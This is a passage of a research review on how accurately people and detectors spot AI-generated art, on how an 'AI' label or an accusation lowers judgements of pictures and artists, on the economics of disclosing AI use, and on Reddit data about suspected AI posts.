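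Detectors can also become less accurate when new generators appear. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors on human paintings and on pictures from two older generators. On unseen pictures from the same sources, the best detector made fewer than 100 mistakes in 30,000. The researchers then tested all five on 10,000 other human paintings and 10,000 pictures from a newer version of Stable Diffusion. The detectors missed 43% to 58% of the AI pictures, but flagged only 0.2% to 8.2% of the human ones. In this test, the outdated detectors' mistakes would have hurt clients trying to catch undisclosed AI much more than they would have hurt artists.

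That result comes from historical styles, from the Renaissance to Surrealism, and may not hold for digital illustration. *AniPrO* (2026) presents a dataset of 15,000 anime-style pictures for testing detectors. It notes that existing detectors mainly target photographs and often overlook features of anime such as flat colouring and controlled lines. The dataset draws on *AnimeDL-2M* (2025), which contains more than a million anime images, and separates human-drawn pictures, fully generated ones and ones that AI partly repainted. Ha and colleagues tested detectors on just 40 human-drawn anime pictures, so the low error rate they found for Hive is weak evidence of how it would classify the full variety of anime-style commissions.

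### How many accusations would be correct

Even when viewers are right 62% of the time, most of their accusations can be false in a community where most pictures are human. In the earlier example of a forum with 100 AI-generated pictures and 900 human ones, viewers with 62% accuracy on both kinds would correctly flag 62 AI pictures and wrongly flag 342 human ones (38% of 900). Only 62 of the 404 accusations, or about 15%, would be correct.

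In general, if b is the share of pictures that are AI-generated, h the share of those that a judge catches, and f the judge's false positive rate, then

share of accusations that are correct = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

A detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI and human pictures does much better. It flags 95 AI pictures and 45 human ones, so 68% of the pictures it flags are AI. Roca and colleagues reported accuracy above 95% for Microsoft's own detector, but they tested it on their set of images, not on illustrations. The table shows the same calculation for error rates from the tests of art.

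| Judge | Test | AI pictures caught, of 100 | Human pictures flagged, of 900 | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog readers | AI Art Turing Test | 58 | 333 | 15% |
| Online workers | Ha and colleagues | 59 | 367 | 14% |
| Professional artists | Ha and colleagues | 75 | 212 | 26% |
| Expert artists | Ha and colleagues | 85 | 187 | 31% |
| Illuminarty | Ha and colleagues | 95 | 607 | 14% |
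| Optic | Ha and colleagues | 99 | 220 | 31% |
| Hive | Ha and colleagues | 97 | 0 | 100% |
| Weakest detector, newer generator | Thakur and colleagues | 42 | 74 | 36% |
| Best detector, newer generator | Thakur and colleagues | 57 | 2 | 97% |

Even the experts would be wrong in about two out of three accusations of AI use. Thakur and colleagues' best detector misses far more AI pictures than the experts do, but an accusation based on it is much more likely to be correct.

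The reliability of an accusation depends as much on the share of pictures that are AI-generated as on the judge's skill. If half the pictures on a site are AI-generated, as in the AI Art Turing Test, viewers with 62% accuracy are right in 62% of their accusations. If only 1% are, those viewers are right in fewer than 2% of their accusations, and even the detector with 95% accuracy is wrong in about five out of six of its accusations. Accusations based on appearance alone are therefore least reliable in the strictest communities, where few members use generators.

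Asking more people does not necessarily help, because viewers tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote on each picture in the AI Art Turing Test would have wrongly labeled five of the 24 human works, including *Giant Ship*, as AI-generated and missed 11 of the 26 AI-generated ones. At those rates, about 24% of accusations in the example forum would be correct.

These calculations assume that a judge gives a verdict on every picture, based on the image alone. Real accusers may speak up only when they feel sure, and they may know that an account posts ten finished paintings a day, so their accusations could be right much more than 15% of the time. But confidence is an unreliable guide. When Alexander asked respondents which picture they were most confident was human-made, 30% chose an AI-generated one.

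In the example with 100 AI pictures in 1,000, even a judge that catches 80% of the AI pictures could flag no more than about 1% of human work if nine out of ten accusations are to be correct. No group of people in these tests came close to that. Thakur and colleagues point out that whoever runs a detector can set it to flag only pictures with very high scores. A forum that uses a detector to judge artists would have to do this and accept that more AI pictures will get through.

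## Experiments on how an "AI" label changes the judgement of a picture

Grassini and Koivisto found that people who suspect AI made a picture tend to like it less, but in their study the dislike could have come before the suspicion. Label experiments can avoid this problem by telling some people that a person made a picture and others that AI made the same picture. If researchers assign the labels at random, nothing else differs systematically between the groups, so a consistent difference in their ratings must come from what they believe about who made the picture. In most of these experiments, people like a picture slightly less when it is labelled as AI, and their judgements of its depth and worth fall by more. The label's effect on what people will actually pay is much less certain.

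### The same picture with two labels

*Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) reported two online experiments with 30 AI-generated pictures from the website ArtBreeder. Half were abstract and half showed something recognisable. Each picture carried a random label, "human-created" or "AI-created", so different participants saw different labels on the same picture.

In the first experiment, 149 people rated each picture from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it, how beautiful and profound they found it, and how much money it would be worth. They also had to repeat what the label had said, and the researchers discarded the 113 answers out of 4,470 in which they got this wrong. The human label raised all four ratings, by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings are spread) for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for worth. If ratings follow a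 bell curve, one random person's score for human-labelled pictures would be higher than another's score for AI-labelled ones about 55% of the time for liking and 67% of the time for worth, against 50% if the label made no difference.

In the second experiment, 148 new participants liked recognisable subjects more than abstract ones by 0.75 points, about three times the effect of the label on liking (0.24 points). The label had a larger effect than the type of subject on ratings of worth (0.52 points against 0.35).

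Participants also thought the human-labelled pictures had taken more time and effort, and found them more moving and more personally meaningful. When the researchers compared pictures with equal scores for effort, story, emotion and meaning, the human label no longer increased liking, except for pictures that participants credited with the most effort. This fits the effort heuristic but is weak evidence for it. Participants gave all these ratings together, and may have credited a picture with more effort because they already liked it.

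Other experiments produced the same basic result. *Defending humankind*, a set of four experiments with 1,708 people, found that participants liked the same artwork less when it had an AI label because they saw it as less creative and felt less awe. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people rated an image without knowing who had made it, then rated it lower after learning that it was AI-made. A follower who admires an illustration and then reads a comment accusing the artist of using AI is in a similar position.

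It is harder to say whether the AI label takes something away or the human label adds something. *Struggle Premium* (2026) interprets the results of Bellaiche and colleagues as a bonus for human work, but every picture in those experiments had a label, so there was no neutral rating to compare with. The answer matters to artists. If the AI label lowers ratings, mainly the accused lose. If the human label raises them, artists who cannot prove how they work miss out even when nobody accuses them. (People also think more of an artist's part in a joint human-AI work after seeing work by AI alone, according to *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*.)

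### First impressions, reflection and short descriptions

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, took more care to rule out visible flaws. They made 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, paired them with human paintings, and asked more than 240 people to pick the AI painting in each pair. They kept 94 AI paintings that people had not identified significantly more often than chance. Young adults in three laboratory experiments then rated only these paintings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

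In the first experiment, 65 people saw two paintings side by side, one labelled as made by AI and the other as made by a human. Paintings received an average score of 4.87 with the AI label and 5.29 with the human label.

The second experiment tested whether the label affects first impressions or later reflection. Half of the 126 students saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind, and rated it on instinct. The others looked for at least five seconds and were told to think about what the work meant. The gap in ratings between the labels was 0.11 points after a glance and 0.45 after reflection. Everyone had to click on the correct label before each painting appeared, so even the students who only glanced at the paintings had noticed the labels.

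Wang and colleagues suggest that people who reflect on a painting look for the intention behind it, and give up if they think there was none. The researchers did not measure this. Their instructions told the reflecting group to consider the painting's "intended creative meaning", which may have encouraged people to look for intention and reminded them that a machine may not have any.

If viewers struggle to find meaning in AI-labelled work, suggesting a meaning should help. In the third experiment, 67 people read a description of about 30 words with each of 24 paintings, while another 60 saw only the labels. GPT-4 drafted the descriptions and the researchers edited them. Each one named what was visible, offered a possible meaning and pointed out something to notice. For a painting of a lone figure in a snowy forest, the description suggested that the greys and bright flecks might evoke stillness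 or longing. No description mentioned an artist, a machine or anyone's intentions, and each painting had the same description whichever label it carried.

Across both groups, AI-labelled paintings scored 5.03 and human-labelled ones 5.29. Without descriptions the scores were 4.77 and 5.17, and with descriptions they were 5.29 and 5.41. The descriptions raised scores for AI-labelled paintings by about half a point and for human-labelled ones by about a quarter of a point, so the gap shrank from 0.40 to 0.12. The remaining gap is statistically significant, but its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.23. The descriptions had little effect on first impressions. People found AI-labelled paintings less pleasant at first sight, by 0.19 points with descriptions and 0.24 without.

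The AI label lowered ratings by 0.26 points overall, as if one viewer in four had taken off a single point and the rest had ignored the label. The margin of error is only about 0.08 points either way, so the effect is reliable, but it is small. Whether a painting was figurative or abstract made more than twice as much difference.

The table shows each gap as a share of the rating scale's full range so that the two sets of experiments can be compared.

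| Experiment | Rating | Advantage of the human label | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellaiche and colleagues, second experiment | Liking | 0.24 | 6% |
| | Beauty | 0.23 | 6% |
| | Profundity | 0.37 | 9% |
| | Worth | 0.52 | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues, pairs side by side | Liking | 0.42 | 7% |
| Wang and colleagues, half-second glance | Liking | 0.11 | 2% |
| Wang and colleagues, reflection | Liking | 0.45 | 8% |
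| Wang and colleagues, no description | Liking | 0.40 | 7% |
| Wang and colleagues, with description | Liking | 0.12 | 2% |

Wang and colleagues thought that showing the labels side by side had probably made the gap larger. Their later results give little sign of this, since the gap was about as large when people reflected on one painting at a time.

The benefit of the descriptions may not carry over to other kinds of work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people rated creative writing lower if they believed AI had written it or helped write it. The penalty persisted when the researchers tried several remedies suggested by earlier studies.

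### Everyday beliefs about creativity

In *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) explains the penalty through "lay theories", untrained people's beliefs about how art is made. Such people expect a flash of inspiration, visible effort, and a finished work they can trace to a particular person's choices. A generated picture violates these expectations even if it looks good. The paper is theoretical, and Dolese draws hypotheses from earlier research but collected no new data.

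Dolese proposes that the violation causes anger that someone has broken the norms of authorship and unease that a machine can imitate something people thought was uniquely human. The reaction should be weaker when viewers see AI as a tool. Photography met similar objections at first, and was accepted once people learned to recognise the photographer's choices of framing and timing. On this account, viewers should judge an artist who can point to their own decisions in an AI-assisted picture less harshly than one who seems to have handed the work to a machine.

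The third experiment by Wang and colleagues only partly fits this theory. Their descriptions did not mention who had made a painting or how, yet they removed about 70% of the gap. If people marked the paintings down mainly because they could not trace them to a human maker, a sentence about stillness and longing should not have helped so much. The missing maker may explain the rest of the gap. To test this, researchers would have to vary what viewers learn about how a picture was made and measure their anger and unease, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

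### Combining the studies

In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, De Rooij (2025) found that the AI label had a moderate negative effect on judgements of meaning, such as how profound or creative a work seemed (26 studies), and a small effect on emotion and liking (27 studies). By the usual convention, "small" is about 0.2 standard deviations and "moderate" about 0.5, so the first results from Bellaiche and colleagues were typical. The label also had a small effect on how people perceived basic features such as colour, but only six studies had tested this.

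The results varied so much between studies that de Rooij doubts there is any fixed bias against AI art. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the effect was stronger among older people, and stronger online than in laboratories or galleries. Wang and colleagues' participants were mostly in their early twenties, so their results may understate how older clients would react. The stronger effect online could hurt illustrators, whose audiences mostly see their work on a screen. But people who rate pictures for a small fee differ from an illustrator's followers, and de Rooij wants to check the result in more realistic settings.

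De Rooij also told Dolan that many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working on its own, which is not how artists use it and may bring to mind fears of machines replacing people. Those experiments may therefore exaggerate the penalty for an artist who used a generator for one step.

### Ratings and money

A lower rating costs an artist money only if it changes what people buy. *Struggle Premium* reports that 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, but they did not have to spend any money. The "worth" ratings that Bellaiche and colleagues collected have the same weakness, since nobody had to make an offer.

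The preference for human work seems to shrink when money is involved. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the start of a short story labelled as human-written or AI-generated, and measured how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. People rated the AI-labelled story lower, but were willing to give just as much for it and spent as long reading it. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

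The closest equivalent for pictures is an auction experiment by three economists. In *Valuing AI Art* (2024), Lane, Pickard and Walker planned to have 240 people each bid on ten works in a laboratory, using human and AI pictures that people could not tell apart in an earlier test. The Tinbergen Institute's abstract for a talk by Lane, *No Silver Lining* (2025), reports that bidders showed no intrinsic preference for human-made work, although demand for AI works varied with people's attitudes to AI.

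If buyers in general value human-made and AI-generated pictures equally, suspicion should not lower prices in the way the lemons example predicts, because clients would not care how many sellers secretly use generators. But members of an art community that condemns AI are probably more like the bidders who were hostile to it, and they may still pay less for work they suspect.

The auction result is not settled. The plan split the 240 people into four groups of 60, which may have been too few to detect a modest premium. In June 2026 the researchers registered a larger follow-up, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), with bidders from an online panel chosen to match the British population by age, gender and region. Each bidder gets £12 and competes with three others for either art prints or mugs with a haiku on them. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to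 bid what the item is worth to you. Someone who values a print at £6 gains nothing by bidding £4, because a lower bid does not reduce the price and could lose the print to a rival who bids £5.

In July the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) announced a working paper by the three economists and Timo Heinrich, *A Silver Lining?* (2026). Its title turns the earlier "No Silver Lining" into a question, which may mean the team is now less sure of its first conclusion.

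The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field test in which disclosing AI involvement reduced the share of people who clicked on an advert by about 31.5%. These were real decisions by people who had not signed up to judge art. But someone who ignores an advert may distrust the company or the product, so the figure is weak evidence of how much people value an illustration for its own sake.

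### The Monet that people criticised as AI

On 12 May 2026, an X user posted a picture of a real Monet painting of water lilies, claimed to have just generated it with AI in Monet's style, and asked people to explain in detail what made it inferior to a real Monet. *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (John, 2026) reports that the post had 7 million views and thousands of replies listing the picture's faults. People complained that it had no coherent composition or canvas weave, and that it lacked "the mess of humanity".

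The episode illustrates how a false statement about a picture's origin can change what people see in it. Few of those critics would have said the same about a painting labelled as a Monet in a museum. They also gave detailed visual reasons, as people often do when they accuse an illustrator of using AI.

It was not an experiment, however, because nobody showed the same picture to a comparable group with the correct label. The person who posted it also asked for faults. People who recognised or liked the painting could scroll past, and a few thousand replies are a tiny fraction of 7 million views. Some of the complaints may have been fair, since a small image on a phone might not show canvas weave. A proper test would show the picture to two random groups, tell only one that it was AI-generated, and ask both the same neutral question.

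Bellaiche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that came close to this, in which Chiarella and colleagues showed people two abstract paintings by human artists and randomly labelled one as AI-created. Participants tended to prefer the other. This is better evidence about false accusations than the main experiments by Bellaiche and Wang and their colleagues, which showed only AI-made pictures and so never put a false AI label on human work.

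### From a label to an accusation

Participants in these experiments were rating a stranger's picture, often for a small payment, and would never see it again. A client who has paid for a portrait of their own character, and spent a week discussing it with the illustrator, has much more at stake. That client might feel cheated and react far more strongly than a quarter of a point suggests, or might trust the illustrator and ignore the rumour.

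The participants also had little reason to doubt the labels, which came from the researchers. An accusation usually comes from another user, and the artist can deny it. Viewers who only half believe it may mark the picture down by less. But someone who accuses an artist of secretly using AI is also accusing them of lying, and the experiments with neutral labels did not measure how this affects a picture's ratings or the artist's reputation.

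## Experiments and polls on how AI changes the judgement of artists

People who learn that an artist used AI usually think less of the artist, sometimes even when they like the work just as much. They admire a painter less if a chatbot supplied the idea for the painting, and they trust a graphic designer less after the designer admits to using AI. Experiments on how people judge the maker are rarer than experiments on how they judge the picture, and many of them involve office workers rather than artists. The best evidence on people who are only suspected of using AI comes from studies of writing.

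### Human art next to AI art

An AI label lowers ratings most on the qualities that reflect on the maker. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images on eight qualities, from 1 to 7. Half were lesser-known paintings by artists such as Andy Warhol and half were AI-generated in the same styles, but the labels were random. The AI label lowered ratings of how expensive an image seemed by 0.45 points and how skilful by 0.30, but how bright by only 0.08. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

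People rated AI-labelled images 0.18 points lower on average, or 3% of the scale. Horton and colleagues report this as an effect size of 0.51, which sounds much larger because it is the average drop divided by how much the drop varied from person to person. The effect was small but consistent. If the drops follow a bell curve, about 70% of people gave the AI-labelled images lower average ratings.

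AI art can also make human art look better by comparison. In the fourth experiment, 789 people rated two paintings, one after the other. The second painting, which was always labelled as human-made, scored 4.62 for creativity when the first also had a human label and 4.85 when the first had an AI label. There was a similar rise, from 4.95 to 5.14, in the fifth experiment, which used more images and 709 people chosen to represent the US population. Estimates of what the second painting was worth also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance in either experiment.

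Artists can benefit from this comparison only if viewers believe they made the work themselves. When the second painting in the fourth experiment had the AI label instead, its creativity score fell to 4.24 and its estimated value fell from about $148 to $112. More AI art could therefore slightly help an illustrator whom clients trust and do more harm to one whom they suspect of using AI, even if both draw equally well. However, Horton and colleagues ran their experiments between 2017 and 2023, when few people had much experience of AI art.

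### Artists who use AI for part of the work

*Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence* (Messer, 2024) tested how people judge an artist who had help from AI. In the first experiment, 278 people saw the same landscape and read that the artist had painted it in oil on canvas. Some also read that she had brainstormed the idea with a chatbot, arranged the layout from an AI tool's suggestions, or both. The table shows the average ratings of the artist.

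| Source of the idea | Source of the layout | Admiration | Creativity | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | Artist | 4.96 | 3.55 | 5.26 |
| Chatbot | Artist | 4.19 | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| Artist | AI tool | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.78 |
| Chatbot | AI tool | 3.60 | 4.34 | 3.58 |

In Messer's study, participants thought an artist was more creative if she had used AI, but they admired her less because she seemed less authentic. Messer had expected AI use to look creative only while AI was new to art, so this advantage may already have faded.

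Getting the idea from a chatbot had no significant overall effect on how much people liked the painting, but it lowered their admiration for the artist. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* reports a similar pattern in three experiments and a field survey. People judged creative work about equally whether its creator had worked with AI or with another person, but they judged the creators who had worked with AI more harshly. Both groups of creators had help, so having help doesn't by itself explain the harsher judgement.

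The timing of AI use may also matter. In experiments with 5,272 people, *Better Late Than Early* found that creators seemed less creative if they used AI recommendations at the beginning of their work rather than at the end. Messer's painter lost less admiration for using AI to get an idea than for using it to plan a layout, which seems to conflict with that finding, but she did both before she started painting, so the experiment did not test late use.

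Artists can recover some authenticity by explaining what they did. In Messer's second experiment, 116 people read about a painter who generated landscapes with AI, chose one and painted it on canvas. They rated the work's authenticity at 3.00 if he used a commercial generator and 3.81 if he had trained the AI on his own pictures. The rating rose to 4.32 if he also explained that he wanted to combine human and machine views of nature. The explanations did not make people like the work more.

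AI use reduced perceived authenticity less when the artist was working for money. In the third experiment, with 159 people, it lowered authenticity ratings by 2.4 points for paintings meant to express the artist's feelings and by 1.2 points for paintings meant for sale as stock images (pictures sold for general reuse). Messer groups illustrations with stock images. A commissioned portrait of a client's own character is both paid and personal, so it is hard to say which result applies.

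In the sixth experiment by Horton and colleagues, 527 people estimated the human artist's share of the effort in a work made jointly with AI. They credited the artist with 54% if they had just seen a painting labelled as AI-made, but only 37% if they had just seen one labelled as human-made. People who see an illustrator's AI-assisted picture in an online gallery of handmade work are also comparing it with human-made art. But the participants read that the program could paint "entirely of its own accord", which probably made them give the artist less credit than they would give someone who used Photoshop to extend a background.

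### Who counts as an artist

The writer Deni Béchard and the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman surveyed 150 US residents for *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, an opinion article in Scientific American. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked whether people who use AI to make art should be considered artists. 13% said yes, 42% said yes only if the person gives the AI significant guidance, 31% said no and 13% were unsure. With a sample of this size, the larger percentages have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

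More than half of the respondents would therefore call at least some AI users artists, but mostly only if the person had guided the generator carefully. Viewers cannot check this by looking at the picture, so the person would need evidence of their process to show it.

### Trust in people who disclose AI use

Most research on disclosing AI use concerns ordinary jobs. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) covers tasks from routine communication to art, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed AI use, which is the closest result for illustrators. Students had 16% less trust in a professor who used AI for grading. Gentler wording, such as saying that a person had checked the AI's output, did not prevent the loss of trust.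 Trust fell even further when someone else exposed a person's AI use than when the person disclosed it.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann tested possible reasons why people in a workplace setting lose trust in someone who discloses using AI. Disclosure made the person seem less committed and less authentic, and their way of working less typical, and these impressions accounted for the loss of trust. If so, the loss may shrink in offices as AI use becomes normal there, but it may last longer in art communities where members openly oppose AI.

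In four experiments with 4,439 people, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found that people who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and motivated, and that others did see them that way.

Famous artists are not immune either. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*, describes an experiment in which everyone heard the same piece of music. Some people read that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it and others that a first-year student had. Both composers' reputations suffered if participants also read that the composer had collaborated with AI, although people assumed that Zimmer had relied on it less. (Zimmer has said he would not use AI to compose, according to FIU's *AI may boost productivity* (2026).)

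In a second experiment, about an advertising employee, Carnevale and colleagues also tested the effect of saying one does not use AI. Disclosing AI use for creative work hurt the employee's reputation. An employee who said they avoided AI because creativity should come from one's own thoughts had no better reputation than one who said nothing.

That is discouraging for illustrators who write "no AI" on their profiles, since a cheat can write the same words just as easily. But participants already knew that the employee had a strong reputation for creativity, and nobody had accused the employee of anything. A client who is already worried about AI may take an artist's silence about it as a bad sign. Some illustrators in the survey by Jiang and colleagues said that avoiding AI had brought them clients.

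### Suspicion without proof

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) studied people whom others suspect of using AI. It uses "perceptual harms" for cases where the appearance of AI use, true or not, leads people to treat social groups differently. Across three online experiments, 940 participants read press releases attributed to fictional freelance writers and rated how likely they were to hire each writer. People had written all the texts, but the researchers made half of them wordier to arouse suspicion of AI use.

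In the third experiment, the average hiring score was about 75 out of 100 when participants were sure that a person had written the text and about 40 when they were sure that AI had. The other two experiments had similar results. But suspicion may not have caused the whole drop, because participants may have suspected AI when they thought a text was bad. The researchers also asked directly about AI, which may have made people more suspicious than usual. The experiments did not test images, and participants were not making real hiring decisions.

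Participants thought AI had written 42% of the texts credited to men and 35% of those credited to women. They also suspected 42% of the texts credited to writers with East Asian names and 35% of those credited to writers with white American names, but this second difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style. Participants suspected Black and white writers about equally. Luccioni and LaCroix's examples suggested that accusations fall disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors. These experiments do not confirm that pattern, but they used press releases by strangers, which are very different from published novels. When participants suspected two writers equally, the writers' gender, race or nationality made no significant difference to their chances of being hired.

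The second experiment by Horton and colleagues is a rough equivalent for pictures. Some of its 415 participants learned that the images were a mix of human and AI work, but not which were which. They rated the images as less skilful than participants who heard nothing about AI did. They also judged the images less expensive, but this difference could have been due to chance. The lower skill ratings fit the lemons model.

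Real customers also suspect named authors of using AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books one to three stars. About 4% of the reviewers suspected that AI had written the book, as did 35% of those reviewing books about generative AI. Some pointed to evidence such as leftover chatbot responses, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. The book with the most such complaints still averaged 4.1 stars overall.

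### Whether it pays to disclose

Suppose, with invented figures, that an illustrator used a generator for part of a commission with a fee of 100. If the illustrator discloses this, the client pays 30% less, or 70. If the illustrator hides it, there is a 20% chance that the client finds out and pays nothing, so the illustrator receives 80 on average, more than by disclosing. We can't work out how much less a real client would pay from the fall in trust that Schilke and Reimann measured.

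For a single order, hiding pays if

chance of exposure × share of the fee lost if exposed < share of the fee lost by disclosing.

Disclosing AI use would pay better than hiding it if the chance of exposure rose above 30%, or if clients took less than 20% off the fee for disclosed use. Messer's second experiment suggests that artists who explain their part in the work might get a smaller deduction, but wording the disclosure more gently, as Schilke and Reimann tried, did not prevent a loss of trust.

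The result also changes if the illustrator hopes for more work. Suppose every order is worth 100 and exposure loses the illustrator both the current order and all later ones. An illustrator who always discloses earns 70 per order. One who always hides has an 80% chance of being paid for the first order, a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) for the second, and so on.

| Number of orders | Average earnings if the artist always discloses | Average earnings if the artist always hides |
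|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 140 | 144 |
| 3 | 210 | 195 |
| 5 | 350 | 269 |
| 10 | 700 | 357 |

Illustrators benefit from hiding AI use for one or two orders, but from the third onwards they benefit from disclosing it. An established illustrator therefore has a strong reason to disclose, but someone who can open a new account under another name each time they are caught does not, because their reputation doesn't carry over to the new account.

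In the table, artists who disclose AI use are assumed to keep getting orders. If an art community expels members for any use of AI, an artist who discloses could also lose later work there, and would again earn more by hiding it. A rule meant to keep AI out could therefore encourage members who use it to lie.

Creators might benefit more from being honest about using AI if their past disclosures were public. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) tested a system for crediting AI use on social media posts. Fourteen viewers said profile information, including a creator's disclosure history, influenced how much they trusted the creator's post. But one viewer said they trusted AI-generated content less even when the publisher disclosed it.

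False accusations reduce the added risk of secretly using AI. Suppose clients accuse 20% of artists who secretly use a generator and 15% of artists who draw by hand, and every accused artist loses the fee. Secretly using a generator then raises the chance of losing the fee by only five percentage points.

The calculation also leaves out how artists feel about using AI. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people, in which creators associated AI-assisted work with more guilt and shame than work made without AI. These feelings may keep some artists from using AI secretly even when they would benefit from it.

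Having to disclose AI use may also change how artists work. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes two experiments in which people made pictures with an image generator. Most of those who expected a label disclosing the AI left the creative work to the generator, because they feared that viewers would not recognise their own contribution. A simple label could therefore lead some artists to replace AI-assisted work with AI-generated work.

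## What the records of art platforms show

Art platforms record what people post, view, bookmark and buy, so researchers can use these records to study behavior outside experiments. On Reddit, commenters suspected AI in only a small share of pictures up to the end of 2023, but their suspicion outlasted the first wave of openly AI-generated posts and became more hostile. On several other platforms, artists who did not use AI posted less after image generators arrived. Competition from AI pictures and anger about training data could explain that fall even if nobody suspected these artists of using AI.

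### Admitted and suspected AI pictures on Reddit

Matatov and colleagues began with a list of 276 Reddit forums. They removed those that were not about visual art, along with one for AI art, and kept the 57 that a public archive covered. Of these, 24 banned AI pictures and the other 33 had no rules mentioning AI. The data run to the end of 2023.

The researchers searched the titles, texts and comments of picture posts for 68 keywords, mostly phrases containing "AI" or the names of generators. Removing bots and spam left 28,405 texts. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, sorted these by whether they implied that AI had made the attached picture, mentioned AI images without implying this, or were unrelated to AI images. The researchers checked 100 texts of each type by hand and found that GPT-4o had sorted 93% of post titles correctly, 82% of comments by the person who posted the picture and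 84% of comments by other users.

A keyword search alone would have greatly overcounted accusations. Other users wrote 19,113 comments that contained a keyword, but GPT-4o classified only 7,322 of them as implying that AI had made the picture. Many of the rest discussed AI art in general or said that the picture was not AI-generated. GPT-4o's classifications were 84% accurate, so the totals are approximate. The search also missed accusations that contained none of the keywords, such as a remark about a sixth finger.

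In 5,998 posts, the person who posted the picture said or implied that AI had made it. Commenters said or implied this about 4,375 posts, including 576 from the first group. In the other 3,799, the poster had not admitted using AI. In 2022 and 2023, admitted and suspected posts together made up about 0.49% of all picture posts.

Nobody knows how many of those 3,799 pictures came from a generator. The count doesn't separate correct accusations from false ones, and the detection tests suggest that many could be false.

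### Timing and tone

The number of admitted AI posts rose from January 2022, peaked in August, when Stable Diffusion came out, and then fell. A single account made 602 of them between January and May 2022, but the pattern is the same without those posts. Suspicion rose sharply around August, stayed at its peak until January 2023 and remained fairly high afterwards.

Matatov and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the drop in open AI posts: the novelty wore off, forums changed their rules, or people became reluctant to admit using AI. The Reddit counts don't show whether people posted fewer AI pictures or kept posting them without saying so. If they kept posting them, commenters had good reason to stay suspicious. If they posted fewer, commenters were becoming warier while the problem shrank, as the moral panic explanation predicts.

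| | Forums that ban AI pictures | Forums with no rule about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forums | 24 | 33 |
| Picture posts, all years | 3,710,420 | 2,183,990 |
| Posts with admitted AI use | 4,458 | 1,540 |
| Posts with suspected AI use | 3,334 | 1,041 |
| Negative share of suspecting comments, January to March 2023 | 39% | 28% |
| Negative share of suspecting comments, October to December 2023 | 42% | 51% |
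| Newcomers still posting after a month, if their first picture was openly AI | 8.6% | 17.8% |
| All newcomers still posting after a month | 23.5% | 18.7% |

Comments that suspected AI became more negative during 2023, especially in forums with no rule about it. At the start of the year, most of these comments were neutral or positive, so many of the posts the study counted as "suspected" did not attract an angry accusation. By the end of the year, about half of the suspecting comments in forums without a rule were negative. Matatov and colleagues suggest this may be because forums with a ban had better control over AI posts. In a forum without a ban, members who object to a picture have no rule to ask a moderator to enforce, so an angry comment may be their only way to act.

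People in forums with a ban were quicker to suggest AI. In those forums, about 40% of the first comments suggesting AI came within an hour of the first comment of any kind, compared with less than 30% in the others. However, the researchers classified the forums by checking their rules only once, and some of the 24 may have introduced a ban partway through the period. Forums with many AI pictures, or many members who hate them, may also be more likely to adopt a ban. The differences between the two groups therefore do not show the effect of a ban.

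Suspected posts had more votes and comments than other picture posts. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that one viewer in 10,000 will accuse the artist of using AI, whatever the picture looks like. The chance that at least one of n viewers does so is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 1,000 viewers and more than 99% for 50,000. An illustrator whose work becomes popular should therefore expect an accusation sooner or later, even if viewers in general have not become more suspicious.

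### Newcomers who post AI pictures

People posting their first picture in a forum accounted for about 7% of all picture posts, but for 25% of openly AI-generated pictures in forums with an AI ban and 23% in other forums. Generators may have given people who could not draw a way to take part. When people whose first picture was openly AI-generated posted again, about half of their later pictures were also openly AI-generated.

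In forums that banned AI pictures, only 8.6% of newcomers who posted them were still posting there after a month, compared with 23.5% of all newcomers. Moderators may have banned some of these newcomers, and others may have left because of hostile comments or because nobody responded. In forums without a rule on AI pictures, newcomers who posted them stayed about as often as anyone else.

These figures give commenters a reason to link new accounts with AI. But newcomers disclosed AI use for only a small minority of their pictures, and beginners who draw by hand also have new accounts with no posting history.

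### How a rare accusation can affect many artists

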